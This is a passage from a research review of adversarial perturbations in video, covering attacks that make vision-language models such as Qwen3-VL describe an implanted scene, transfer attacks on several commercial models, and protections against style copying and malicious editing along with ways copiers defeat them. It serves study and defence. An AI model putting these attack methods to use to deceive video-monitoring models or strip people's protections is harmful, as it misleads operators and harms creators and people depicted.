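| Photographs | 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| Photographs | 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| Photographs | 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% |
| Videos | 1/255 | 35.9% | 70.3% |
| Videos | 2/255 | 63.3% | 90.6% |

Changes of one level caused complete replacement in 46 of the 128 video pairs, while changes of the same size to photographs caused almost none. With so few pairs, the true rate for similar videos could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 44%.

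The 70.3% probably includes some answers that the attack didn't cause. The researchers also adapted an older attack, which almost never implanted a target. At 1/255, the model named the target as the main subject in 1.6% of these videos but answered "yes" when asked about the target in 16.4%. Some pairs may share content, or the model may sometimes answer "yes" too readily. The strict test is less affected by this problem because the model also has to name the target unprompted.

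A third attack trained the perturbation to make the model name the target in reply to one question. At 2/255, the model confirmed the target in 60.2% of videos but denied the source in only 28.9%, and complete replacement reached 6.3%. These results show why the strict test also covers the source, since this attack produced a false answer without removing the evidence for the true one.

### Why the videos were easier to attack

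The large gap between videos and photographs doesn't show that video is inherently more fragile. The photographs came from a different dataset, COCO, and covered 102 categories of subject, compared with 36 for the videos. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would compare each clip with single frames taken from it.

The number of frames doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers changed the sampling rate so that Qwen3-VL read 4, 10 or 20 frames, complete replacement at 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63%. Extra frames give the attack more pixels whose small changes could add up, as argued earlier, but each pair of frames also produces its own tokens, which the attack has to change separately.

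Frame pairing may matter more. Qwen3-VL also turns a photograph into one frame pair, but the attacker has only one picture to alter. Two video frames give the attacker up to twice as many pixel values for each set of tokens. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it could account for only part of the gap.

### Descriptions that blend two scenes

Many attacks that failed the strict test still produced false descriptions. In one example at 1/255, the source was a scene from a film and the target showed someone peeling a potato. Qwen3-VL's detailed description was of a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but outdoors, with the woman and the watermark from the film. When prompted for the main object, the model output "banana", which was in neither clip.

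One attack altered a clip of a cat to make the model describe a cooking clip instead. The model described a cook pouring and scraping a creamy sauce, but it also mentioned a bottle with a red cap and patterned tiles from the cat clip. The attack narrowly failed the strict test because the model named a bowl as the main object instead of the sauce. Successful attacks could also blend the two scenes. After a successful attack at 4/255 on a photograph of a dog, the model described a tabby cat lying on the stone steps from that photograph. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call this "semantic fusion". The language part of the model receives tokens that carry traces of both scenes and produces a single coherent description.

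At 1/255, the false content was confirmed in about a third of the videos, but the replacement was incomplete. At larger budgets, about a quarter of the videos still produced these mixed descriptions. An operator who reads only the text could find a mixed description more convincing than a complete replacement, because some details match what they expect from the footage.

A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. This matters less for two of the three main conditions, which depend on yes-or-no answers. The judge had more room for error in deciding whether an answer named the target, for instance when it used a near-synonym.

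The study had no human participants, so its only evidence that the changes are invisible is the limit it set on their size. Viewers in the bird survey almost always missed changes of one level in photographs. The changes in this study would probably be even harder to notice in playback, because the attack altered only the sampled frames, which were about half a second apart at the main setting. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar also stored these frames without loss and gave the model exactly the frames they had altered. Their result therefore measures the model's sensitivity, and they say it doesn't show what an attack on a deployed service would require.

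The one-level result for video comes from only one model. Tests on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, used only photographs and gave similar results. On an older model, LLaVA-1.5, the method didn't converge within the number of steps allowed.

### Models the attacker can't inspect

In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in which the attacker has to rely on transfer. They trained a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for a frame in one pass, with the small open model InternVL-2.5-1B as the substitute. The training rewarded perturbations that made the correct answer less likely and moved the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame. They trained the generator first on a large collection of captioned images and finally on video.

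The perturbation budget was 16/255, sixteen times the smallest in the Qwen3-VL study. The researchers then tested the perturbed videos on seven other models, using questions about clips 30 seconds to 6 minutes long. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. For comparison, the researchers also repeated X-Transfer, a fixed pattern designed to fool image models, on every frame.

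| Model | Clean video | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| QwenVL-2.5 7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

The scores fell by about 6% to 14%, so the models still answered most questions about as well as before. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is the average margin by which CAVALRY-V beat the best competing attack, not the size of this fall. On GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, CAVALRY-V lowered the score by 0.18 and X-Transfer lowered it by 0.17, a margin of 5.9%.

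The repeated X-Transfer pattern was made for images, but it achieved nearly four fifths of CAVALRY-V's average effect. As with C3D, an attacker doesn't necessarily need a perturbation that changes with the video. Another attack in the comparison, GCMA, also altered the frames but lowered the scores of the five open models by no more than 0.02, so altering the frames doesn't by itself explain the damage.

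Models still answered some questions correctly under attack. In one example, a model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but correctly explained non-Newtonian fluids, presumably from what it had learned in training. Average scores on a general set of questions may therefore understate the attack's effect on questions that require looking closely at the video.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also measured whether the perturbation moves with the scene. They used optical flow to shift one frame's perturbation to where it should appear in the next frame, then compared it with that frame's actual perturbation. A perfect match scores 1. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84 and independent noise scored −0.53, so CAVALRY-V might shimmer less, but this measurement didn't involve viewers. In the M-Attack-V2 test, viewers often spotted altered photographs at the same perturbation budget.

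The Qwen3-VL and CAVALRY-V results are hard to compare directly because the first counts descriptions completely replaced with a chosen scene, while the second measures a general loss of accuracy. Still, an attacker who could inspect the model changed its account of many clips with changes of one level, while an attacker without that access lowered scores only modestly with changes of sixteen levels.

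Several papers from 2026 examine why perturbations are hard to transfer between models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that vision-language models rely on different parts of an image, so a perturbation that removes one model's evidence may leave another's intact. The parts that correspond to words in the text are more consistent between models, and concentrating the perturbation there improved transfer. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) use a model's answers, rather than a substitute model's attention, to locate vulnerable regions. Both papers study still images, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to video.

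Video models can also weaken perturbations designed for images. *VidDoS* (2026) studies attacks that waste computing power by making a model produce very long answers. Existing image attacks of this kind barely lengthened video models' answers. The paper attributes this to how the models combine frames, which filters out changes that differ between frames. The attack on Qwen3-VL also used different perturbations for different frame pairs, but it computed them through the model's own frame-combining steps, which would explain why they survived.

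### Defences

Most of the evidence for defences of vision-language models comes from still images. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) groups these defences into methods that change training, methods that adapt the model while it is in use, and methods that clean the input or its features without changing the model. Training against attacks works, but it takes a lot of computation and may not protect against kinds of attack left out of the training.

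*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) retrains the image encoder on pictures perturbed at 4/255. It reports better resistance both to direct attacks and to perturbations transferred between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The 4/255 limit is well above the one-level changes that altered Qwen3-VL's answers about video, so this kind of training could plausibly help against them. Testing that would require repeating the video attack on a retrained model.

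Defences that need less computation can leave much of the damage in place. Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, break the encoder's features into simpler components and rebuild them from the main ones to try to remove the perturbation. On attacked photographs from the Flickr30K dataset, CLIP ranked the correct match between picture and caption first 19.8% of the time with the defence, up from 7.5% without it.

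The effects of all these attacks appear only in the model's label or text. Someone who watches the altered cat clip still sees a cat, and the sauce appears only in the model's answer. Li, Song and colleagues expected an operator to become suspicious if a classifier labelled part of a baseball game "applying makeup". A missed alarm is harder to catch. If a classifier in a care home mislabels a fall, the operator may get no alert prompting them to check the video.

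## An experiment that tested both viewers and models: protecting video from style copying

Few studies test viewers and models on the same perturbed footage. In 2024, Passananti and colleagues did so with perturbations meant to protect a video's style from being copied. They asked artists how noticeable the perturbation was in a playing video, and asked other people whether an image generator trained on the frames had learned the style. With each frame perturbed independently, up to 70% of artists noticed the perturbation, and a copier could undo most of the protection by averaging neighbouring frames. The team's own method, Gimbal, keeps the perturbation similar from frame to frame. It was less noticeable to viewers and protected the style better against models.

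### Copying a style from frames

To copy a style, a person downloads a publicly available text-to-image generator and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a small set of pictures in that style, often fewer than 20. The generator can then produce new pictures in the same style from written prompts.

Video is a rich source of pictures for someone copying a style. Five minutes at 60 frames a second contains 18,000 frames, often with the same character seen from many angles. Passananti and colleagues found a tool that downloads anime episodes and picks out good frames of a chosen character.

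The experiment covered 80 videos of five kinds: video games, Japanese anime, animated films, nature documentaries and human actions. For each video, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator from 2022, on different versions of the frames. For most kinds of footage, 30 frames were enough. The study did not include models that generate video, so its results apply to image generators of that period.

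### Protection one frame at a time

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are tools for protecting still pictures. All three look for a small perturbation δ that minimises

distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(T)),

where x is the picture, Φ is the part of a generator that turns a picture into a list of features, and T is a target picture that looks very different. A person still sees x, but a generator trained on x + δ receives features closer to those of T and learns the wrong style.

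Glaze makes its target by redrawing the picture in a contrasting style. Mist normally uses a black-and-white pattern as its target, and also computes gradients through the steps the generator takes to turn noise into a picture. Anti-DreamBooth is designed to counter DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, and trains substitute generators while it computes the perturbation. Passananti and colleagues rebuilt all three tools and gave them the same way of choosing targets, so the rebuilt versions may not perform the same as the released programs. Three of the five researchers also helped develop Glaze.

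The tools choose targets partly at random, which makes the perturbation harder to reverse but also means that two runs on the same picture give different perturbations. This causes no trouble in a still image. In a survey for *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, over 92% of 1,156 artists said the changes were too small to disrupt the value of their art. But when a video is protected frame by frame, the pattern changes at every frame, which causes the flicker described earlier.

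Protecting every frame is also slow. Each frame takes about 35 seconds on a data-centre processor, so a five-minute video at 30 frames a second takes 88 hours.

### Averaging the perturbation away

The randomness that causes the flicker also lets a copier remove the protection. Consecutive frames of a slow scene show nearly the same picture under different perturbations, so averaging them keeps the picture and shrinks the perturbations. If the perturbations are independent and each has a spread of σ, averaging n frames reduces the spread to σ/√n, which is about 45% of σ for five frames.

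Perturbations that resemble each other shrink less. If any two frames' perturbations have a correlation of ρ, the spread after averaging is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

and the change from one frame to the next has a spread of σ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation between frames | Left after averaging five frames | Change from frame to frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 45% of σ | 141% of σ |
| 0.5 | 77% | 100% |
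| 0.9 | 96% | 45% |
| 1 (same pattern throughout) | 100% | 0% |

Raising the correlation therefore reduces flicker and makes averaging less useful to a copier. The calculation assumes that the scene is still.

Averaging the frames of a moving scene blurs it, so Passananti and colleagues' attack averages only the parts of the picture where consecutive frames differ by less than a set threshold. It treats larger differences as movement and leaves those parts unchanged. The researchers chose to average five frames because using more blurred the picture and recovered little more of the style. They also tried blending two frames and using FILM, a neural network that generates an in-between frame, but both methods removed less of the perturbation.

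The attack was weaker in practice than expected from the 45% figure. Averaging left the distance between the features of the protected and original frames at about 70% of its earlier value for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and for Glaze at 65% on video games and 85% on human actions. Movement probably explains some of the shortfall, and perturbations computed with the same encoder for nearly identical frames may not be fully independent. Partial removal still made copying work again on most footage.

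### How Gimbal works

Gimbal can work with any of the three tools. It removes most of the randomness between similar frames:

1. Group consecutive frames, starting a new group when the average pixel difference between two frames passes a threshold.
2. Average all the frames in the group and redraw the result in another style. This is the target for the whole group. For anime, the researchers used an impressionist style after Van Gogh.
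3. Compute the first frame's perturbation from scratch.
4. Try that perturbation on the next frame and measure how much the distance to the target changes. If the change is 0.06 or less, reuse the perturbation as it is. If it is between 0.06 and 0.45, use the perturbation as a starting point and adjust it. If it is larger, compute a new one towards the same target.
5. Repeat for each later frame, starting from the perturbation before it.

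Using one fixed perturbation for the whole group would resist averaging better, but Passananti and colleagues found that its protection weakened after small movements. Gimbal lets the perturbation vary somewhat so that it stays effective as the scene changes. Carrying perturbations forward also cuts the time for the five-minute example from 88 hours to 11.

### What artists noticed

The viewer test was part of a survey of 305 artists who volunteered through Twitter. They watched two ten-second clips, one protected frame by frame with the rebuilt Glaze and one protected with Gimbal and Glaze. They rated the perturbations on a five-point scale from "not noticeable at all" to "very noticeable". The noticeability rate is the share who chose "noticeable" or "very noticeable", as Passananti and colleagues report for two kinds of footage:

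| Footage | Frame by frame | Gimbal |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | 70.30% | 21.29% |
| Japanese anime | 48.73% | 18.27% |

The paper prints margins of about ±1 beside these percentages. Those margins are too small to be sampling error in percentage points, but they may be the standard deviations of the five-point ratings. The percentages match whole numbers of people if 202 artists rated the video-game clips and 197 rated the anime. With samples of that size, each percentage would be uncertain by roughly 5 to 7 points, far less than the gaps between the methods.

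The order of the clips is a bigger concern. The paper calls the frame-by-frame clip the first and the Gimbal clip the second, and doesn't mention switching them. After a clip full of flickering grain, a fainter perturbation may look almost clean, which would exaggerate Gimbal's advantage. But the first clip showed the artists what to look for, which could have made Gimbal's perturbation easier to spot. Showing half the artists the clips in reverse order would have helped separate these effects. A drop of 49 points is probably too large to come from order alone, but the true drop could be noticeably smaller or larger.

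The paper also doesn't mention using an unprotected clip as a control. Some artists may have mistaken compression marks or the footage's texture for a perturbation, particularly since they knew from the question that one was there. Participants in Hwang and colleagues' test sometimes reported a difference between two identical clips. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can tell how many of the 21.29% saw Gimbal's perturbation. About one artist in five noticed it if none would have given a clean clip the same rating, but if 15% would have, Gimbal would be close to unnoticeable in this test.

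The rate could also understate visibility, because it leaves out everyone who chose one of the lower three points on the scale, and some of them may have seen a faint change. The share of viewers who could see the perturbation may therefore be higher or lower than a fifth.

A repeated pattern can leave a film over moving objects. Viewers might also see the pattern jump when Gimbal starts a new group or computes a perturbation from scratch. The survey didn't ask what people had noticed.

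### How strong the perturbation was

Passananti and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 0.07 but didn't give the scale. That limit is nearly 18 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 9 levels if they run from −1 to 1, as Stable Diffusion's image encoder expects. The limit was therefore either slightly above the 16/255 used in some of the photograph tests or close to 8/255, which matters when comparing the viewer results.

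The reported pixel differences don't settle the question. The average difference between protected and original frames is between about 108 and 126 for nearly every tool and kind of footage, which is impossible under either reading if the differences are in levels. One possible cause is unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, which can't store negative numbers and turns a difference of −5 into 251. If about half the changes are negative, the average comes out near 128 even when the changes are small. This explanation is a guess, but the pixel differences shouldn't count as evidence of the perturbation's strength.

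A fainter perturbation might have protected the footage nearly as well. On four video-game clips, an automatic measure of protection improved little once the perturbation limit passed 0.05. Artists rated only one strength, so the study doesn't show how many would have noticed a weaker version.

### Whether copying still worked

To test the models, Passananti and colleagues recruited 220 people through Prolific. Participants saw five frames from a video beside five pictures from a fine-tuned generator and rated how well the generator had copied the style. The protection rate is the share who judged the copying unsuccessful.

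The rate was 17.7% for unprotected video. Frame-by-frame protection raised it to a mean of 64.3% across the three tools, but averaging neighbouring frames brought it down to 23.8%, removing almost nine tenths of the benefit. With Gimbal, the rate was 64.5% even after averaging.

The artists, who rated only video games and anime, gave similar answers. For video games protected with Glaze, 92% judged the copying unsuccessful before averaging and 19% after it. With Gimbal, the figure after averaging was 98%.

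The averages hide large differences between kinds of footage. These are the protection rates from the 220 general participants for Glaze, the only tool in the noticeability test:

| Footage | Unprotected | Frame by frame | Frame by frame, averaged | Gimbal, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| Japanese anime | 21% | 66% | 21% | 55% |
| Animated films | 15% | 45% | 15% | 37% |
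| Nature documentaries | 9% | 78% | 18% | 65% |
| Human actions | 15% | 71% | 42% | 49% |

Gimbal clearly restored protection for video games and nature documentaries. It did little for human actions, where the share of participants who judged the copying unsuccessful after averaging rose by only about 7 points. That difference could be due to chance even if all 220 participants had rated both versions. For animated films, Gimbal more than doubled the share, but only to just over a third. The mean across these five kinds of footage is 59% for Gimbal with Glaze, somewhat below the 64.5% for all three tools.

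Some of Gimbal's score may come from the averaging itself. Passananti and colleagues never tested copying from Gimbal's frames without the attack, and averaging can blur frames enough to make them worse training material. When they averaged unprotected frames from four anime videos, an automatic classifier failed to place 19% of the generated pictures in the right genre, up from 15%. Both the 64.5% and 23.8% figures include averaging, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it does make the match between 64.5% and 64.3% less meaningful.

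The same automatic score matched human judgments poorly. For video games protected frame by frame with Glaze, the classifier still failed to recognise the genre in 71% of generated pictures after averaging, compared with 49% for unprotected footage. Human ratings, however, showed no remaining protection.

Passananti and colleagues also tried to defeat Gimbal by forcing it to start a new group between two similar frames, so that their perturbations had different targets. Averaging those two frames reduced the distance to the original features by only 5% to 6% compared with the ordinary averaging attack. This is modest reassurance, because a two-frame attack was unlikely to remove much of the distance anyway. Blending two independently perturbed frames had removed only about 13% of it for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

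### Later tests of the protection

Consistency between frames doesn't help against a copier who can clean each frame separately. A month after the Gimbal study, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on still pictures by ten artists. They tried four ways around the protection. In one, which they call noisy upscaling, they added random noise to each picture and passed the result through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and removes noise.

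Participants compared pictures from generators trained on cleaned-up protected art with pictures from generators trained on unprotected art, judging quality and style separately. Hönig and colleagues found that a copier could get around all three tools, sometimes with results as good as those from unprotected art. Even switching to an ordinary fine-tuning script, without trying to remove the perturbation, weakened Glaze considerably.

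Given these findings, the 64.5% for Gimbal looks like a best case. Passananti and colleagues used one fine-tuning setup and tested only attacks that combine frames. Noisy upscaling needs just one frame, so Gimbal's consistency across frames offers no obvious defence against it. But Hönig and colleagues didn't test Gimbal, and the noise or upscaler might affect compressed video frames differently from artwork.

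Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the particular attacks in the study. Hönig and colleagues argue that updates can't solve the underlying problem, because an artist has to publish first and a copier can choose a method later. An update also can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded. *StyleGuard* (2025) includes random changes and cleaning methods in its calculation of the perturbation, which could help against similar methods, but the developers still have to guess what copiers will use. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues find that most protective perturbations have been tested only against fixed or weakly adapting opponents, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

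No one seems to have independently repeated the Gimbal viewer test. Copiers can now also fine-tune models that generate video, and *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* studies this newer threat, though for people's faces rather than artistic style. It fine-tuned LTX-2.3, a video generator, on clips protected at a budget of 0.1 and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person. On one collection of talking faces, the similarity score was 0.598 for unprotected clips and 0.544 with Mist on every frame, so Mist did very little even without any averaging.

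The cause seems to be the video encoder, which compresses several frames into each set of features. When the researchers encoded and reconstructed a single protected frame, it came out nearly black, but when they did the same with a whole protected video, the scene gradually reappeared in the later frames. It also reappeared when they used the same pattern on every frame of a moving scene. A perturbation like Gimbal's, computed for an image generator, may therefore fail on a video generator even though it resists averaging.

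The paper's own method learns a sequence of nine perturbation frames that repeats through the video. It computes them through the video encoder and builds each frame on the average of the earlier ones. This lowered the similarity score on the talking faces to 0.077. On another collection, dropping the requirement that each frame build on earlier ones improved the score from 0.160 to 0.010, but filtering the video over time then raised it to between 0.22 and 0.31. The version that kept the requirement stayed at roughly 0.1 in the filtering test described earlier.

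The paper calls these perturbations imperceptible but didn't test viewers. It used VMAF, an automatic score that predicts how good a video looks to people, where higher is better. On the talking faces, unprotected clips scored 99 and clips with random noise at the same budget scored 93. The new method scored 83 and Mist 75, so both probably looked worse than the random noise.

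## When the change becomes visible only in the edited or generated video

A model that edits or animates footage compresses it into a code and generates new pixels from that code. A perturbation that few people would notice in the source can therefore leave the generated video distorted, motionless or showing a different person. Researchers have frozen some generated videos with changes of 4 levels and replaced the person in others with changes of 8, but disrupting a larger recent model took changes of 32. People rated the generated videos in most of these studies, but not in the one that used 32 levels. The evidence on how the perturbed source videos look comes almost entirely from automatic scores.

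### How a small shift reaches new pixels

The editors and animators in these experiments are mostly latent diffusion models. They turn random noise into a picture or video by removing a little noise at a time, and they work on a compressed code instead of on pixels. A perturbation reaches the output in five steps:

1. An encoder compresses each frame, or each group of frames, into a code. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a frame of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values, into 16,384 numbers.
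2. The perturbation shifts the code. Each number in the code depends on many pixel values, so small changes that push it the same way add up, as they do in a classifier's score.
3. The model removes noise over perhaps 25 steps, guided by the code and usually by a written prompt. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so an early shift can alter the layout that later steps fill in.
4. At every step, attention lets each part of a frame draw on other parts and other frames. A shifted code changes what it draws on, and a fault in one frame can spread to the rest.
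5. A decoder turns the finished code into pixels.

The budget limits only the source, so the output can differ from a normal result by any amount.

Attention works on small pieces of the code called tokens. For tokens i and j, the model computes a match score s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers computed from tokens i and j. The attention weight from token i to token j is exp(s_ij) divided by the sum of exp(s_ik) over all tokens k.

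Suppose a token in frame 10 can draw on only two others, one from the source picture with a score of 2 and one from frame 9 with a score of 1. It takes 73% of its information from the source and 27% from frame 9. If a perturbation lowers the source's score to 0, those shares swap, and the token depends mostly on frame 9, which may also have taken less information from the source for the same reason.

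These steps can also repair damage. Attention can carry undamaged content from other frames into a faulty one, and the prompt guides every step toward a normal scene. Whether a perturbation causes a visible fault depends on whether the damage or the repair is stronger.

### Editing a protected video

In an early test on video, Li, Yang and colleagues (*PRIME*, 2024) collected 35 clips of ten famous people and tried two kinds of malicious edit, one that added nudity, blood or drugs and one that replaced the person with somebody else. Their protection changes each pixel value in every frame by at most 8 levels. They computed it on a public image generator, without using the editing software or the prompt.

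The perturbation for each frame pushes the generator's output towards a target picture. PRIME picks a target that differs from the frame and also from the previous frame's target, so that attention can't easily repair one frame from its neighbours. Viewers then rated the edited videos from 1 to 5:

| Rating of the edited video | Nudity or violence, unprotected | Nudity or violence, protected | Changed identity, unprotected | Changed identity, protected |
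|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 2.99 | 1.54 | 3.17 | 2.44 |
| Match with the prompt | 3.54 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 3.19 |
| Naturalness | 2.95 | 1.56 | 3.09 | 2.36 |
| Stability between frames | 3.06 | 1.68 | 3.04 | 2.24 |

PRIME was much less effective against changes of identity. Forgeries made from the protected clips looked worse, but viewers still thought they matched the prompt fairly well, with a score of 3.19. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the editing software, which also used the outlines and estimated motion in the source clip. A perturbation aimed at the generator's code may leave that information almost intact.

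In their automatic tests, with protection computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, edits of the protected clips had a PSNR against edits of the unprotected clips of 18.3 dB for nudity or violence and 16.9 dB for changed identities. The two sets of edits therefore typically differed by about 31 and 36 levels, although the protection had changed the source clips by no more than 8 levels.

The viewers didn't rate the protected sources. Choosing a new target for each frame probably makes the perturbation change between frames too, so the source could shimmer like the frame-by-frame protection in the Gimbal study.

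*VideoGuard* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets the movement in a clip instead. Many editing tools begin with inversion, which runs the noise-removal process backwards to find a starting noise that reproduces the clip. Cao and colleagues noticed that this noise carries the clip's movement. When they kept it and changed the prompt, the new subject moved like the old one, but when they used random starting noise, the movement was unrelated.

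VideoGuard computes its perturbation in two stages. It first searches near the clip's own starting noise for a version that leads to a broken video. The search treats all frames as one object and minimises the sum, over the early noise-removal steps, of

(distance from a target code) + λ · (distance between the frame-to-frame changes in the two codes).

The target is zero. The second term attacks motion, and λ sets its weight. With a large λ, the edited video kept its content but lost its motion. Cao and colleagues found that λ values between 5 and 10 worked best.

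The altered starting noise exists only inside the model, so an owner can't publish it. The second stage looks for a change to the video that makes inversion produce roughly the same noise. Computing gradients for every pixel would take too much memory, so VideoGuard tries many short lists of numbers for each frame and gradually moves them towards the best ones found so far. For eight-frame clips, the first stage takes 30 minutes and the second takes 40 on a data-centre processor.

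The tests used 80 clip-prompt pairs and three editors: Tune-A-Video, FateZero and Video-P2P. For comparison, the researchers added random noise or applied PhotoGuard, a protection tool for still pictures, to each frame separately.

| Source given to the editor | Similarity of neighbouring frames | Match with the prompt | Viewers' rating of consistency | Viewers' rating of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
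| Clean | 90.91 | 18.50 | 4.80 | 3.50 |
| Random noise | 92.33 | 15.48 | 4.78 | 3.47 |
| PhotoGuard on each frame | 91.82 | 17.68 | 4.75 | 3.52 |
| VideoGuard | 81.55 | 8.46 | 2.60 | 1.60 |

Adding random noise to the clips lowered the automatic prompt score by about 3 points, nearly a third of the 10-point fall under VideoGuard, so some of that fall may not depend on a carefully computed pattern. Viewers, however, rated edits of the noisy clips almost the same as edits of the clean ones. Their quality rating fell from 3.50 to 1.60 under VideoGuard, which is much better evidence that the pattern itself matters.

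Cao and colleagues saw almost no effect at a budget of 4/255 and severe damage at 32/255. They recommend 8/255 to 16/255. They judge how visible the change is by structural similarity and treat scores of 0.75 to 0.85 as suitable for human viewers. That standard is lenient, since the five face-protection methods compared at the start all scored at least 0.89. Sen and colleagues also found that structural similarity didn't predict what viewers noticed.

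The form of the perturbation is another reason for caution. When Cao and colleagues replaced the optimised numbers with random ones, the clip's colours shifted. If the optimised numbers also shift the colours, and by different amounts in each frame, the protected clip could flicker like the tint that viewers easily detected in Hwang and colleagues' test.

### Whether protection disrupts editing at all

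The strongest challenge to these tools comes from work on still pictures. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited protected and clean pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same five random seeds for both. A seed fixes the random choices a generator makes, so the same seed, picture and prompt normally give the same result.

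The experiments used PhotoGuard to protect ordinary photographs and Mist or Glaze to protect artworks. Some prompts asked for a small change, such as turning a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin into a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. Others asked for something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch, or for a new artistic style. Two automatic measures, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, scored how well each edited picture matched its prompt.

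The table gives the share of pictures whose edits matched the prompt at least as well after protection as before:

| Edit | Protection | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a photograph | PhotoGuard | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Unrelated prompt for a photograph | PhotoGuard | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| New style for a photograph | PhotoGuard | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| New style for an artwork | Mist | 54.2% | 56.9% |
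| New style for an artwork | Glaze | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If protection made no difference, scores would rise about as often as they fell, so the baseline is roughly 50%. The figures for Mist and Glaze are only slightly above that, so those tools seem to have had little effect. For photographs in a new style, PhotoGuard seems to have helped the person editing them.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to how diffusion models treat noise. A perturbation makes the picture's code noisier, and the model replaces noisy areas with new content based on the prompt. To check this, they replaced PhotoGuard's pattern with random noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels, and the results again matched the prompt more closely on average.

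The study is good evidence against the claim that these tools make editing fail. It doesn't settle whether a forger gets what they want, because a forged picture of a particular person has to follow the prompt and still show that person, and prompt match measures only the first. A generator that discarded the source and drew a new picture from the prompt would match the prompt very well, but the picture would no longer show that person. Viewers could judge whether the person was still recognisable, but the study used automatic scores.

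PRIME and VideoGuard also differ from the tools in this study because they perturb whole clips and try to break the links between frames, which a still picture doesn't have. The results agree about PhotoGuard, since applying it frame by frame in VideoGuard's tests hardly changed how viewers rated the edited videos. With random noise, however, prompt scores rose for still pictures and fell for video. The editing methods may explain this difference, because VideoGuard's tests used inversion, while ordinary picture editing starts by adding fresh noise to the code.

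### Animating a single picture

Image-to-video models need only one picture, which they animate according to a prompt. An owner can protect the picture, or a frame that someone might take from a video, by adding a perturbation. A still image has no frame-to-frame flicker, so the earlier viewer tests with photographs are the best guide to how visible the perturbation is in the source.

I2VGuard (Gui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was among the first protections made for this purpose. It pushes the picture's code, the model's attention and the unfinished video towards those of a black video, and also pushes the unfinished video away from the model's normal output. *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) reports that I2VGuard worked clearly only on Stable Video Diffusion, an early model, and improved little on earlier methods when its developers tried it on the newer CogVideoX.

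Long and colleagues looked for the reason in Wan 2.1, a larger open model with 14 billion parameters. Wan makes the picture the first frame of a sequence and fills the rest with blank frames. Its encoder compresses the sequence into a series of codes, one for each stretch of time, and each code depends only on frames from that stretch and earlier ones. The perturbation is only in the first frame, so it shifts the first code strongly and later ones less and less.

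Because of this dilution, the later codes also contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the optimiser concentrates the allowed perturbation on the opening of the video. When Long and colleagues adapted PhotoGuard to attack Wan's encoder, the attack damaged the first frame, but the original content soon returned. The protected face videos described earlier recovered in a similar way when a different encoder reconstructed them.

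The prompt then undoes some of the remaining damage. At each layer, the model adds information from the text to information from the picture, so a prompt that describes the picture well keeps pulling the video towards a sensible scene. Long and colleagues tested this on a picture of a swan, using an image network to measure how different the unfinished frames looked from those of a clean run. After an attack on the encoder alone, the difference shrank by about 0.010 per step. Tang and colleagues explain the effect in still pictures similarly, saying that the text fills in what the perturbation has disturbed.

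Immune2V tries to counter both effects. It replaces the blank frames in the target with copies of another picture, so that every code has something to move towards, and adds up the distances for all the codes. It also runs the model on the clean picture with an unrelated prompt, such as a firework exploding, and records the model's internal features as the video degrades. It then optimizes the perturbation to produce similar features when the prompt is normal. For the swan, the difference still shrank, but by about 0.007 per step, so Immune2V slowed the recovery by roughly a third.

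The main test used 50 pictures and videos of 17 frames. Lower scores mean more disruption:

| Source picture | Budget | Similarity to the source | Consistency of the subject | Smoothness of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 84.97 | 95.88 | 96.26 |
| Random noise | 32/255 | 81.15 | 95.49 | 96.58 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder only | 32/255 | 73.36 | 93.63 | 95.44 |
| Immune2V | 8/255 | 84.41 | 93.19 | 95.72 |
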